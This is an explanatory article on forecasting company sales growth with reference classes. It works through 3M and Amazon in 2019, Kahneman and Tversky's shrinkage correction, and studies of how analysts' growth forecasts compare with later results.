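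| 25 April | −1% to 2% |
| 25 July | −1% to 2% |
| 24 October | −1.5% to −1% |
| Actual | −1.5% |

3M made the big cut to its range in April, when it announced that first-quarter sales had fallen by 5% and organic sales by 1.1%. Demand was weakest in China and from makers of cars and electronics. 3M kept the new range in July, but the outcome still fell below it. Only the October range, set when 3M already had nine months of results, contained the outcome.

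Guidance cannot be compared directly with the reference class, because the class counts total sales, including sales gained by buying other companies. In 2019, acquisitions (less businesses sold) added 1.3 percentage points to 3M's growth, and exchange rates subtracted 1.7. 3M's October announcement included the newly completed purchase of Acelity, a healthcare company. Largely because of such deals, total sales rose 2.1% in the fourth quarter while organic sales fell 2.6%. An analyst who left Acelity out would have been forecasting a different quantity from one who included it, and such differences can explain part of the spread between forecasts.

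The January 2019 consensus of $33.4 billion was too high by about $1.3 billion, or 3.9 percentage points of growth. Acquisitions and exchange rates nearly cancelled out over the year, so the shortfall was mostly in organic sales. By January 2020, days before 3M announced its results, the consensus had fallen to $32.1 billion, according to Trefis' *Will 3M Report An Earnings Beat?* (2020). That was almost exactly right, but results for three of the year's four quarters were already public.

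The forecasts made at the start of the year were too optimistic, but their position in the distribution did not show it. Net of inflation, the January consensus was at about the 34th percentile of the class and the outcome at about the 25th, both ordinary positions. The inside view gave a more useful warning. Ogg pointed to the trade dispute between the United States and China and to slowing economies, and wondered where the growth that analysts expected would come from.

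The January consensus was closer to 3M's actual result than a forecast that the company would repeat its 2018 growth of 3.5%, which would have missed by 5.4 points. But a forecast of no change would have missed by only 1.9 points, about half the consensus error. Replacing the January forecast with the class median would have made it much worse, because the median was almost 10 points above the actual result after inflation. This is one company in one year, so it can't show which method is better in general.

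The miss was only nine percentiles, but 3M's earnings fell well short of its own forecast. In January 2019, the company expected to earn $10.45 to $10.90 per share. It earned $9.10, 13% below the bottom of that range, even excluding large legal charges and the cost of removing its Venezuelan subsidiary from its accounts.

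## Amazon, 2019: analyst forecasts in the upper part of the distribution

Analysts expected far more growth from Amazon than from 3M. Theising collected 43 forecasts of Amazon's sales growth from 2018 to 2019. They ranged from 13.93% to 22.82%, with a mean of 17.19%. Median growth in Amazon's one-year reference class was 2.73%.

Theising thinks this difference should make forecasters reconsider their predictions. Theising and colleagues, who compared the same forecasts with an earlier reference class, write that analysts should have good reasons for such optimism, even about a company famous for growth. They don't tell the analysts to lower their forecasts in either paper.

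### Three classes, three percentiles

How unusual the forecasts look depends on the reference class. Theising's class has 1,073 cases chosen by the nine-variable method. Theising and colleagues' class has companies whose operating margin changed by a similar amount over six years (Amazon's had risen by 4.16 points). They also give growth rates for a class based on size, which for Amazon is the largest 1% of companies by sales. The table shows the percentiles of the forecasts and of Amazon's actual growth in each class.

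| Reference class | Median growth | Lowest forecast (13.93%) | Mean forecast (17.19%) | Highest forecast (22.82%) | Actual growth after inflation (about 18%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine variables | 2.7% | 73 | 77 | 80 | 77 |
| Margin change | 3.7% | 77 | 82 | 88 | 83 |
| Size | 2.3% | 84 | 88 | 93 | 88 |

The figures for the size class come from adding up the shares of cases in its growth bands and interpolating. In that class, 90.05% of cases grew by 20% or less and another 5.52% grew by 20% to 25%, which puts the highest forecast at about the 93rd percentile. The same method works well for the margin-change class, where it puts the highest forecast at the 87.9th percentile, compared with 88.25 from an exact count.

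The three classes have similar medians but differ in how often companies grow very fast. More than 12% of the nine-variable class grew by over 45% in a year, compared with 3.5% of the margin-change class and none of the size class. As with 3M, small companies in the first two classes make the forecasts look more ordinary than they were for a company with $233 billion of sales. About one in five cases in the nine-variable class grew faster than the highest forecast, compared with about one in fifteen in the size class.

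The size class is the most demanding comparison, but its percentages are all multiples of 1/181, which implies only 181 cases. Of these, 18 grew by more than 20%. In the one-year backtest, the size classes scored best with a five-year window. If this class also uses that window, some of the 18 cases are probably Amazon's own earlier years.

Sales fell in 41% of the cases in Amazon's one-year, nine-variable class, compared with 34% in 3M's one-year class, even though Amazon had just grown by 31% and 3M by 3.5%. Amazon looks stronger in Theising's ten-year classes, which give it a 41.4% chance of growing more than 5% a year, compared with 24.2% for 3M. The one-year class seems to miss much of what set Amazon apart, so the gap between the analysts' forecasts and the class median is a reason to doubt the class as well as the analysts.

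### What happened in 2019

Amazon (2020) reported that its sales rose 20% in 2019, from $232.9 billion to $280.5 billion, or 22% excluding changes in exchange rates. Digital Commerce 360 gives the unrounded increase as 20.5%, which is about 18% after two points of inflation.

As with 3M, Theising doesn't mention whether the forecasts include inflation. If they do, they should be compared with Amazon's nominal growth of 20.5%, which beat the mean forecast by 3.3 points. If they don't, Amazon beat the mean by about one point. Either way, the result was inside the analysts' range. Removing inflation from the forecasts would lower their percentiles by one to five, still leaving the mean forecast well above the middle of every class.

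A forecaster who replaced the analysts' mean with the median of the nine-variable class would have missed by about 15 points. A forecast halfway between the two, 10%, would have missed by about eight. Amazon was also cautious in its own guidance. In January 2019 it expected first-quarter growth of 10% to 18%, according to its *2018 Annual Report*. In its third-quarter results, it forecast fourth-quarter sales of $80.0 billion to $86.5 billion, and actual sales were $87.4 billion.

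### Whether the advice was wrong

The result counts in the analysts' favour. If the nine-variable class described Amazon's prospects correctly, growth of 18% or more had a probability of about 23%, so the result was not very surprising. But it was also close to the mean forecast. In the class, 4.75% of cases grew by between 15% and 20%, or just under 1% of cases per percentage point. An analyst who expected 17.19% growth, on a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 points, would have given a probability of nearly 10% to the one-point band around 18%. The result was therefore about ten times as likely under the analyst's forecast as under the class, or about seven times if the forecasts included inflation.

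The standard deviation of 4 points is an assumption, and the dates of the forecasts are unknown. If analysts made the forecasts late in 2019, when most of the year's sales were already public, their closeness to the result is less impressive.

Even if accepted in full, this evidence concerns only Amazon, whereas the advice applies to any company whose forecasts are this far up the distribution. Testing the advice would require collecting many such forecasts and checking whether results fell short of them on average. Amazon is also unrepresentative, because a company well known for high growth is more likely than most to grow fast again.

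The advice was also to check the reasons, and an analyst who found them sound in early 2019 would have kept the 17%. The result would refute the advice only if it had been to forecast the class median. A better criticism is that the advice is vague, because both papers require good or valid reasons without explaining which reasons qualify.

### Amazon's own record

For every base year from 1995 to 2017, Theising built a one-year reference class for Amazon and compared it with the company's growth in the following year. Amazon grew far faster than its class in the first three years, with growth of 2,891% after 1995 and 823% after 1996. After that, its growth was usually close to the 75th percentile of its class and ranged between the 50th and the 90th. Theising suggests that this record may validate the analysts' forecasts for 2019, which were between the 73rd and 80th percentiles.

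Someone who knew only where Amazon usually finished in its class, and nothing about its products or plans, could have forecast growth of about 16% after inflation, the 75th percentile of its latest class. Actual growth was about 18%. The analysts' mean forecast was more than 14 points above the class median but only about one point above the 16% forecast.

Luck is unlikely to explain the record. If Amazon's position in its class were random each year, its chance of finishing above the median 20 years in a row would be about one in a million, and Theising's data cover only 21,808 firms.

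A record like this supports a high forecast only if the forecaster measures both against the same kind of class. In Theising's record, Amazon was usually near the 75th percentile of classes that include many small firms. Among companies of its own size, where the 75th percentile is growth of only about 9%, it would usually have ranked much higher.

The older years also deserve less weight. Amazon had sales of $15.7 million in 1996, about one fifteen-thousandth of its 2018 sales, and the causes of its ninefold growth the next year had little to do with its prospects in 2019. The annual report has more relevant figures. Sales were $89.0 billion in 2014 and grew by 20%, 27%, 31% and 31% in the next four years. The mean forecast for 2019 was below all four of these rates, and the highest forecast was above only the 20%.

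Giving weight to Amazon's two decades of beating the median risks counting some evidence twice, because the nine-variable method already includes the past year's sales growth. But that is only one year of growth and one variable among nine, so the reference class mostly leaves out the longer record.

Amazon kept growing after 2019. Its sales rose by 38% in 2020, to $386.1 billion, and by 12% in 2025, to $716.9 billion. From 2015, when sales were $107.0 billion, to 2025, they grew by an average of 21% a year. In 2016 an analyst had forecast 16% a year until 2025, a rate no company so large had sustained for that long, and this proved too low. These later results could not have justified a forecast made in 2019, and they are part of the reason people now choose Amazon as an example. A fair test of whether a company's past growth is evidence about its future growth would take every company that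 had outgrown its reference class for 20 years and see how it did next.

### Which reasons justify a gap

A reason for forecasting growth above the class has to distinguish the company from the other members of the class, and its effect has to be large enough to explain the gap. The mean forecast for Amazon was 14.5 percentage points above the median of the nine-variable class, which is about $34 billion of extra sales in one year on a base of $232.9 billion. The annual report shows how much of that gap several common reasons could have explained.

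Growth in a new line of business is a good reason for a high forecast, in proportion to the line's share of sales. Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power and storage, grew by 47% in 2018, to $25.7 billion, but that was only 11% of Amazon's sales. If AWS grew by 47% again, it would add $12 billion, or 5.2 points of growth for the whole company. The rest of Amazon would still have to grow by 13.5% to reach the analysts' mean of 17.2%. Amazon would also reach that mean if AWS slowed to 35% and everything else grew by 15%. Cloud computing therefore explained about a third of the gap at most, and an analyst also needed a reason to expect strong growth in retail.

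A fast-growing business line is a stronger reason to forecast high company growth when it makes up a larger share of sales. According to Amazon's *Net sales increased 20% year-over-year* (2026), AWS grew by 37% in the second quarter of 2026. It made up about 21% of sales and contributed roughly 7 of the company's 20 percentage points of growth. In 2018, AWS grew faster but contributed fewer than 5 of 31 points.

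Signed orders are often better evidence than a trend, because customers have already committed to buy. At the end of 2018 Amazon had $19.3 billion of contracted sales that it had not yet recorded, mostly for AWS. The contracts had an average of 3.3 years left, so if spread evenly they come to about $6 billion a year, less than a quarter of AWS's 2018 sales. They made a collapse in cloud sales less likely but were weak evidence that sales would grow. Orders could justify a forecast far above the reference class if the amount due next year were well above the company's current sales.

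Recent growth can justify a forecast in the upper part of the distribution once the analyst removes whatever will not recur. Amazon's 31% growth in 2018 is a poor guide because Amazon bought the grocery chain Whole Foods in August 2017, so most of 2018 was compared with months before the purchase. According to the quarterly figures in the annual report, growth was 43%, 39%, 29% and 20% through 2018. The last quarter was the first with Whole Foods fully included in both years. A forecast that repeated that quarter's 20% growth would have missed the 2019 result by less than a point, compared with more than ten points for a forecast that repeated the 31%. The analysts' mean forecast implied a modest slowdown from the latest quarter, which made it easier to defend than its percentile suggests.

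Some other arguments for a high forecast are much weaker:

- **Amazon had plenty of room to grow.** In the annual report, its founder Jeff Bezos wrote that Amazon had a low single-digit percentage of the retail market and that nearly 90% of retail was still offline. Most companies have a small share of a large market, including many whose sales are falling. Room to grow removes one objection to a high forecast, but it gives no reason to expect the growth.
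- **Amazon's profit margin was rising.** Both of Theising's methods already use the change in margin to choose the class. An analyst who raises a forecast above the class for this reason is using the same fact twice.
- **Amazon was known as a growth company.** Reputation adds nothing to the record of actual growth, which can be measured, and it may outlast the growth itself.
- **All 43 analysts expected fast growth.** They had read the same annual report and the same guidance, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than 43 independent judgements would be.

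Analysts who relied on the retail business as a whole were right, even though its largest part, Amazon's online stores, was not the fastest-growing. Digital Commerce 360 reports that sales from these stores, about half of the total, rose by 14.8% in 2019, to $141.25 billion. Everything else, including AWS and the fees that Amazon charges other sellers, grew by about 27%. An analyst who checked only whether the online stores could grow by 17% would have lowered the forecast, correctly expecting the stores to grow more slowly but wrongly concluding that the whole company would too.

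## How far to revise: Kahneman and Tversky's correction of 1979

An analyst with good reasons to expect a company to outgrow its reference class must still decide how much of the gap between the forecast and the class average to keep. Kahneman and Tversky proposed a rule for calculating this in *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), a report for the US Department of Defense that they published as a paper in 1979.

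The rule corrects the habit of making forecasts as extreme as the impressions they are based on. Suppose an editor admires the manuscript of a novel and says that only one in twenty comparable books impressed him more. If someone then asks him for a sales forecast, he will probably put the book in the top 5% for sales, although he would admit that book sales are very hard to predict. In earlier experiments, reported in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky found this habit in statistically sophisticated people as well as naive ones.

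If the editor's impressions were unrelated to sales, his best forecast for every book would be the average. If they predicted sales perfectly, he could rely on them entirely. In every realistic case, the best forecast lies between the average and the forecast based on his impressions alone.

### The five steps

1. **Choose a reference class.** For a book, this could be the author's other books, books on the same topic, or all hardcover novels. The author's other books are the most natural comparison, but the new one could easily sell more or less than any of them.
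2. **Find the distribution of outcomes in the class.** The forecaster needs the average and some idea of the spread, from records if they exist and otherwise from questions such as what share of these books sell more than 15,000 copies. In the example, the average is 4,000.
3. **Make an inside estimate.** The editor uses what he knows about this book and forecasts 12,000 copies.
4. **Judge how predictable the outcome is.** The measure is the predictive correlation, which is the correlation between a forecaster's predictions and the actual outcomes. It runs from 0 for no information to 1 for perfect foresight.
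5. **Move the estimate towards the class average**, using the correlation as the share of the distance to keep:

corrected forecast = class average + predictive correlation × (inside forecast − class average)

Statisticians call this kind of adjustment shrinkage. With a correlation of 0.6, the editor's forecast becomes 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies.

Step 4, estimating the correlation between predictions and outcomes, is the hardest. A forecaster with a record of past predictions can calculate the correlation from it. Without a record, the forecaster can compare the task with others of known difficulty. An editor might think he predicts book sales better than sportscasters predict football scores, but worse than weather forecasters predict the temperature two days ahead. Or he can estimate how often he would correctly pick the better seller of two books. Kahneman and Tversky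 double that proportion and subtract one, so an editor who would be right 80% of the time gets a correlation of 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6.

They call this a crude approximation, and it makes the correction too strong. If predictions and outcomes both follow bell curves, someone who picks correctly 80% of the time has a correlation of about 0.81, which gives a corrected forecast of about 10,500 copies. Someone who picks correctly 60% of the time has a correlation of about 0.31, while the approximation gives 0.2.

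People also tend to overrate their own accuracy. Past outcomes look more predictable in hindsight than they were, and strong hunches that came true are easier to remember than the rest. Kahneman and Klein argue in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* that judging an intuition requires looking at how predictable the environment is and what chance the person had to learn it. A forecaster's confidence is therefore a poor guide to the correlation.

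Kahneman and Tversky thought their procedure was workable but had not evaluated it systematically. More than forty years later, Theising and colleagues still listed a backtest of corrected analyst forecasts as future work. The statistical argument for the rule is solid, but how well it works for sales forecasts depends on how well a forecaster can estimate the inputs.

### The rule applied to Amazon

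Theising and colleagues' class for Amazon, built on changes in operating margin, has a trimmed mean of 4.93%. The analysts' mean forecast for 2019 was 17.19%. With a correlation of 0.3, the corrected forecast is

4.93 + 0.3 × (17.19 − 4.93) = 8.6%

and with a correlation of 0.8 it is 14.7%. If the analysts' figure still included two points of inflation, the results would be 8.0% and 13.1%.

Amazon's sales grew by 20% in 2019, or about 18% after inflation, so the uncorrected forecast was closest. But a correction can only move a forecast towards the class average, so even a well-chosen one increases the error whenever a company beats a forecast that was already above that average.

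Amazon's growth of 18% was also unsurprising under either correction. Kahneman and Tversky's companion rule for ranges multiplies the width of the class's range by √(1 − correlation²). In Amazon's class, the middle 90% of cases ran from about −23% to 38%, a width of 62 points. A correlation of 0.3 narrows that only to 59 points, and a correlation of 0.8 narrows it to 37. Centred on the corrected forecasts, the ranges are roughly −21% to 38% and −4% to 33%, and 18% is well inside both. Assuming bell curves, growth of 18% was about twice as likely with a correlation of 0.8 as with 0.3, which is weak evidence for the higher figure.

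The correlation should also be higher for an average of several analysts' forecasts than for a single analyst's, because averaging cancels some of their individual errors. The 17.19% is an average of 43 forecasts, so it should be shrunk less than a forecast from one of those analysts.

### How well past growth predicts future growth

Mauboussin and colleagues use the same formula in *The Base Rate Book*, with a multiplier estimated from data. They generally advise leaning on the inside view where skill determines the outcome and on the outside view where luck does. A listener who has heard a concert pianist play one piece can predict the quality of the next without any statistics about pianists. Next year's return on a mutual fund, by contrast, depends mostly on luck. If a fund returned 12% when similar funds averaged 8%, and the correlation is 0.1, the estimate of the manager's true skill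 is 8 + 0.1 × (12 − 8) = 8.4%.

To find the multiplier for sales, Mauboussin and colleagues compared growth in one period with growth in the next for the world's thousand largest listed companies from 1950 to 2015, after inflation. The correlation was 0.30 for one-year periods, 0.17 for three-year periods and 0.19 for five-year periods. Rearranging the formula shows what these figures mean for the weights:

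corrected forecast = (1 − correlation) × class average + correlation × inside forecast

A forecaster who knows only a company's past growth would give the outside view 70% of the weight in a one-year forecast and more than 80% in a three- or five-year forecast. For horizons of three years or longer, the suggested approach is to start from the median of the reference class and look for reasons to move away from it. For gross profit as a share of assets, which has a correlation of 0.95 from one year to the next, the suggested starting point is last year's figure.

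These correlations measure how persistent growth is, not how accurate analysts are. An analyst also knows about orders, prices and acquisitions, and should do better than someone who only extrapolates past growth. A persistence of 0.30 is a reasonable lower benchmark for a competent one-year forecast, but using it as the multiplier for an analyst's own forecast probably shrinks that forecast too far toward the average.

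Amazon, for example, grew by 31% in 2018, or about 29% after inflation. Shrinking that 29% toward the class average of 4.93% with a correlation of 0.3 gives 4.93 + 0.3 × (29 − 4.93), or about 12%. Shrinking the analysts' forecast of 17% with the same correlation gives only 8.6%. The second calculation corrects for the same thing twice, because the analysts had already come about halfway down from 29% to the class average.

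### How extreme a sound forecast can be

A sound forecast is the average of the possible outcomes, given what the forecaster knows. Its errors then have no correlation with the forecast itself, because otherwise the forecaster could use the pattern to improve it. The outcome is the forecast plus such an error, so the covariance between forecast and outcome equals the variance of the forecasts. Dividing by both standard deviations shows why the ratio of the two spreads equals the correlation:

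predictive correlation = standard deviation of forecasts ÷ standard deviation of outcomes

This holds whatever the shape of the distributions. With a correlation of 0.3, sound forecasts for the members of a class vary only 0.3 times as much as the outcomes do.

That limits how often a sound forecast can reach a high percentile. On a bell curve, the 90th percentile of outcomes is 1.28 standard deviations above the average. The standard deviation of the forecasts is only 0.3 times as large, so the same point is 1.28 ÷ 0.3 = 4.27 of their standard deviations above the average. If the forecasts also follow a bell curve, about one in 100,000 would exceed it. The table gives the same calculation for other correlations.

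| Predictive correlation | How often the forecaster picks the faster-growing of two companies | Sound forecasts above the 90th percentile of outcomes | Percentile of outcomes at which the top 1% of sound forecasts begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 60% | 1 in 100,000 | 76th |
| 0.5 | 67% | 1 in 190 | 88th |
| 0.8 | 80% | 1 in 18 | 97th |
| 1.0 | 100% | 1 in 10 | 99th |

Analysts' mean forecast for Amazon was at the 82nd percentile of the margin-change class. With a correlation of 0.3, a sound forecaster would make a forecast that high for about one company in 900, and with a correlation of 0.8, for about one in eight. Few analysts in 2019 would have objected to calling Amazon a one-in-900 company, so its forecast is defensible even at the lower correlation. At that correlation, forecasts that high for a tenth of all companies would be hard to defend. Analysts' forecasts can vary very widely.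 According to Chan et al. (2003), their five-year earnings growth forecasts at the end of 1999 ranged from 8.9% at the 10th percentile to 40% at the 90th.

Mauboussin and Callahan note that real growth rates bunch more closely around the average than a bell curve and have fatter tails. A few enormous growth rates inflate the standard deviation, while the 90th percentile stays fairly close to the average. In *The Base Rate Book*'s data on three-year growth, the average is 8.1%, the standard deviation is 18.7% and the 90th percentile is about 22.4%, only 0.77 standard deviations above the average. With a correlation of 0.3 between forecasts and actual growth, that gap is about 2.6 standard deviations of the forecasts. If the forecasts follow a bell curve, about 1 in 190 will be above the 90th percentile of actual growth. Such forecasts are still rare, but hundreds of times more common than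 the 1 in 100,000 expected if actual growth followed a bell curve too.

Forecasts need not follow a bell curve either, because a forecaster may know a great deal about a few companies and almost nothing about the rest. For example, suppose growth in a class has a standard deviation of 14 points, and two companies in every hundred have just completed an acquisition that will add 30 points to their growth. A forecaster who knows only about the acquisitions will make the same forecast for 98 companies and one 30 points higher for the other two. These forecasts have a standard deviation of 4.2 points, so their correlation with the outcomes is 0.3. But the two high forecasts are sound, and in a class like Amazon's they would be at about the 94th percentile.

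Shrinking those two forecasts by a factor of 0.3 would throw away the forecaster's only knowledge. Step 4 allows for this, because the forecaster estimates how well the type of information available in this case predicts outcomes. A completed acquisition or a signed contract should get a higher correlation than an impression of good management, even when both come from the same analyst. A low correlation across a whole class is a reason to doubt an extreme forecast, but specific information can still justify it.

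### Shrinking a forecast that is already cautious

Step 5 assumes that the inside forecast is as extreme as the forecaster's impression. Kahneman and Tversky suggest that the editor check this by estimating what share of manuscripts would have impressed him more than this one, and what share of the books in the class sold more than his forecast of 12,000. If the shares are about equal, he has matched his forecast to his impression, and the forecast needs the full correction.

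In Amazon's margin-change class, 18% of companies grew faster than the analysts' mean forecast, which puts the forecast at the 82nd percentile. An analyst who was more impressed by 18% of the companies than by Amazon would need the full correction, because the forecast is as extreme as the impression. An analyst who rated Amazon above 99% of them has already corrected a good deal. On a bell curve, the 99th percentile is 2.33 standard deviations above the average and the 82nd is 0.92, so this analyst has kept only about 0.4 of the distance from the average. Applying a correlation of 0.4 as well would leave 0.16 of it.

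A more general formula for the share of the distance to keep covers any set of forecasts:

share to keep = predictive correlation × standard deviation of outcomes ÷ standard deviation of forecasts

When forecasts vary as much as outcomes, the share to keep of a forecast's distance from the average is the correlation, as in step 5. Forecasts that vary more than outcomes need a stronger correction, and those that vary less need a weaker one. Mauboussin and colleagues compared three-year sales forecasts with past outcomes and found standard deviations of 8.3% for the forecasts and 18.7% for the outcomes. If those forecasts had a correlation of 0.3 with the results, the share to keep would be 0.3 × 18.7 ÷ 8.3, or 0.68. Someone who used 0.3 would move the forecasts more than twice as far toward the average as they should.

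The forecasts and outcomes cover different periods, so 0.68 is only illustrative. An analyst with a file of old forecasts could find the figure directly by regressing actual growth on forecast growth and using the slope as the share to keep.

### Borrowing a correlation from a broader class

A correlation measured across all firms can be far too high for a narrow class, because part of it comes from telling one kind of company from another. In the earlier example of slow-growing utilities and fast-growing software companies, a forecaster who knows only each company's industry will predict 5% for every utility and 25% for every software company. These forecasts have a correlation of 0.96 with outcomes across the whole economy, but they don't help predict which utilities will grow faster than others. Someone who chooses utilities as the reference class and then keeps 96% of an analyst's optimism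 about one of them has counted the company's industry twice.

For sound forecasts, the effect of narrowing the class is

(correlation within the class)² = (overall correlation² − share of variance that the class explains) ÷ (1 − that share)

If the overall correlation is 0.30 and the chosen classes explain 5% of the variation in growth, the correlation within a class is about 0.2.

The error can also go the other way, because some industries are easier to predict than others. Mauboussin and colleagues found large differences between industries in the persistence of cash flow return on investment, a measure of profitability that adjusts for inflation. Over four years, the correlation was 0.78 for makers of consumer staples and 0.35 for energy companies. It also varied more across the years for energy, with a standard deviation of 0.12 compared with 0.04 for consumer staples. They do not give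 sales correlations by industry, but if sales growth differs as much, using one multiplier for every industry would shrink forecasts too much for steady businesses and too little for volatile ones.

A forecaster should also measure the correlation over the period of the forecast, because raising the one-year figure to the fourth power can give a poor estimate of the four-year one. For the profitability of consumer staples companies, the one-year correlation is 0.89, which would imply 0.63 over four years, but the measured four-year correlation is 0.78.

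### Mean or median

The formula moves a forecast towards the class average, but in a skewed class the mean and the median can be far apart. The choice between them changes the corrected forecast by their difference times (1 − correlation), so it matters most when predictability is low. In Amazon's margin-change class, the median is 3.70% and the trimmed mean 4.93%. With a correlation of 0.3, using the median instead of the trimmed mean lowers the corrected forecast from 8.6% to 7.7%. With a correlation of 0.8, the forecast falls only from 14.7% to 14.5%.

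The choice between mean and median matters more in other reference classes. Shrinking Amazon's forecast towards the untrimmed one-year mean for all US firms, 115.7%, with a correlation of 0.3 would raise it to 86%. That mean is so high mostly because of small companies. In *The Base Rate Book*, one-year growth for companies with sales of up to $325 million has a mean of 61.0% and a median of 12.1%. For companies with sales of more than $50 billion, the mean is 2.3% and the median is 2.1%, so the choice hardly matters.

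Mauboussin and colleagues recommend the median as the better indicator of a typical result. The mean is more suitable when the forecast will go into a valuation, because a valuation should count the small chance of very fast growth. The formula also assumes the mean. But a few extreme cases dominate the mean, and trimming them removes the kind of success it should include. Choosing a reference class without tiny companies helps more than choosing between the two averages.

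### What the rule gains and what it costs

Shrinking helps most where forecasters know least. The table shows the typical error (the root mean square, which gives large misses extra weight) for three ways of forecasting a class with Amazon's standard deviation of 14.1 points. It assumes bell curves.

| Forecast | Typical error, correlation 0.3 | Typical error, correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| As extreme as the forecaster's impression | 16.7 points | 8.9 points |
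| Class average for every company | 14.1 points | 14.1 points |
| Corrected by the rule | 13.5 points | 8.5 points |

With a correlation of 0.3, or any correlation below 0.5, the uncorrected forecasts are less accurate than forecasting the class average for every company. At 0.3, the corrected forecasts beat the class average, but by only 0.6 points. With a correlation of 0.8, the uncorrected forecasts are already good and the correction barely improves them.

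Forecasts corrected this way are far too low for exceptional companies. In the same class, the fastest-growing 1% would grow by about 43% on average, but a sound forecaster with a correlation of 0.3 would have forecast about 8% for them, close to the class average. Kahneman and Tversky expected experts to object that the procedure almost never predicts an outcome beyond those already seen. They agreed, but replied that a fallible forecaster can catch a few exceptional cases only by wrongly calling many others exceptional. If a forecaster with a correlation of 0.3 predicts that the tenth of companies that look most impressive will become the top tenth, about 22 in every 100 of them will.

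Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on what the mistakes cost. Kahneman and Tversky say that uncorrected forecasts are costly in most situations, so they allow for exceptions. A lender should welcome the correction, because it gains nothing extra when a borrower grows ten times faster than expected and loses a great deal when the borrower fails. An investor who buys small stakes in many young companies can lose no more than each stake, and one success may return many times that amount. For that investor, missing an exceptional company may be a more expensive mistake than backing one that fails.

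Such an investor doesn't need a more extreme point forecast, because what matters is the probability of a very good outcome. Suppose a company impresses a forecaster more than 99% of its class does, and the correlation is 0.3. The corrected point forecast is at about the 76th percentile. But the range of likely outcomes around it is nearly as wide as for the whole class, and the company has about a 27% chance of finishing in the top tenth, compared with 10% for a company picked at random. Kahneman and Tversky note that a decision may depend more on the range than on the best estimate.

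The correction should also weaken as results arrive. By late October, a company has usually reported three quarters of its year, so the assumed correlation between forecast and actual annual sales should be close to 1. Mauboussin and Callahan recommend treating base rates as a starting belief to revise in this way, and they stress that past results do not make an unprecedented growth rate impossible. A forecaster who corrects only once will keep underrating an exceptional company long after its sales have shown that it is exceptional.

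## Analysts' long-term growth forecasts across thousands of firms

Amazon's sales beat a forecast far above its reference class, while 3M's missed one near the middle. Two cases can't show how far a high forecast should usually be adjusted toward the average. Finance researchers have measured this by comparing thousands of past forecasts with the companies' later results.

These studies test forecasts of earnings rather than sales. Many use the long-term growth forecast, an analyst's prediction of a company's yearly earnings growth over roughly the next three to five years. The data company IBES has collected these forecasts since December 1981. Earnings are harder to predict than sales, so a correction estimated from earnings forecasts is probably too strong for sales forecasts.

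### A test for extreme forecasts

De Bondt and Thaler (1990), in *Do Security Analysts Overreact?*, used consensus forecasts of American companies' earnings per share from 1976 to 1984. For each company they took the change in earnings that analysts expected and the change that followed, and fitted a line:

actual change = a + b × forecast change

If every forecast is a true average of the possible outcomes, a is zero and b is 1. Individual companies will still miss their forecasts, but those expected to gain or lose a dollar per share will do so on average. De Bondt and Thaler found that b was about 0.65 for forecasts one year ahead and 0.46 for two years ahead. When analysts expected one company's earnings per share to rise by a dollar more than another's, the actual difference averaged about 65 cents after one year and 46 cents after two.

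A slope below 1 means that forecasts are too extreme in both directions. If an analyst were only too optimistic and added the same amount to every forecast, a would be negative and the slope would be 1. Unforeseeable events don't lower the slope, because they scatter the outcomes around the line without tilting it. The slope falls when forecasts contain variation that the results don't match. Analysts may have given real evidence too much weight, or their judgements may contain random error. The slope is also the share of a forecast's distance from the average to keep when correcting it, which Kahneman and Tversky's editor had to guess.

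Analysts' forecasts can be too extreme even if analysts respond too little to news. Abarbanell and Bernard (1992) argued that the extreme forecasts in De Bondt and Thaler's data could not be an overreaction to companies' recent earnings, because analysts underreact to those. Suppose an analyst forecasts 20% growth for a company whose realistic average is 12%. A good quarter raises the realistic figure to 14%, and the analyst moves to 21%. The analyst has reacted half as much as the news warranted, and the forecast is still seven points too high. Economists likewise revise their forecasts of GDP growth and inflation too little over horizons up to a year, yet those forecasts are too extreme at every horizon, and more so at longer ones.

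### Forecast and actual growth over five years

Chan, Karceski and Lakonishok (2003), in *The Level and Persistence of Growth Rates*, sorted American companies into five groups by analysts' long-term growth forecasts at the end of each year from 1982. They then tracked the per-share growth of each group's surviving companies. The table shows medians, averaged over the years.

| Group by forecast | Forecast earnings growth per year | Actual earnings growth per year, next 5 years | Actual sales growth per year, next 5 years | Dividend yield |
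|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 6.0% | 2.0% | 1.2% | 6.0% |
| Second | 10.2% | 6.5% | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Third | 12.3% | 6.5% | 5.1% | 2.7% |
| Fourth | 15.1% | 8.0% | 6.9% | 1.5% |
| Highest | 22.4% | 9.5% | 9.9% | 0.1% |

Companies with higher forecasts did grow faster, but every group grew more slowly than forecast. The forecasts in the table average 13.2% and actual growth averaged 6.5%, so analysts were about 6.7 points too optimistic overall. The group with the highest forecasts fell short by 12.9 points. About half of that gap was the optimism common to all the groups, and the rest came from analysts overestimating how much faster these companies would grow than the others.

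Across the five groups, actual growth rises by an average of about 0.42 points for each additional point of forecast growth, but the relationship is flatter at the top. Between the second group and the highest, forecasts rise by 12.2 points and actual growth by only 3.0.

The two errors need separate corrections. Shrinking the 22.4% forecast toward the actual average of 6.5%, by keeping 0.42 of the distance between them, gives 13.2%, which is still well above the outcome. Subtracting the general optimism of 6.7 points before shrinking gives 10.4%.

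The amount to subtract from forecasts also changes over time. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2022), in *Belief Overreaction and Stock Market Puzzles*, combined the long-term forecasts for the large American companies in the S&P 500. The level of this combined forecast predicted its later errors. The researchers conclude that good news makes investors too optimistic about the whole market, and especially about some companies. Subtracting the long-run average error will therefore correct too little in a boom.

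The outcomes for the highest group are uncertain. About 38% of its companies disappeared from the data between the first year and the fifth, compared with 23% of the middle group. About a third of those that lasted had started with a loss, so they have no earnings growth rate. To avoid both problems, Chan and colleagues also treated each group as a single portfolio, with companies weighted by market value, and reinvested the proceeds when a company dropped out. The portfolios' earnings grew by 8.0%, 10.7%, 7.2%, 7.7% and 11.3% a year, from the lowest group to the highest, so higher forecasts barely corresponded to faster growth. But large companies dominate these portfolios, and some companies in the lowest group were recovering from depressed earnings.

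Chan and colleagues also asked whether the forecasts contained anything an investor could not find in a newspaper. A company that pays out most of its earnings as dividends has less to reinvest, so a high dividend yield (yearly dividends as a percentage of the share price) should go with slower growth. The gap in dividend yield between the highest and lowest groups was 5.9 points, not far from the 7.5-point gap in their actual growth. Over long horizons, analysts' forecasts predicted earnings growth about as well as dividend yields did.

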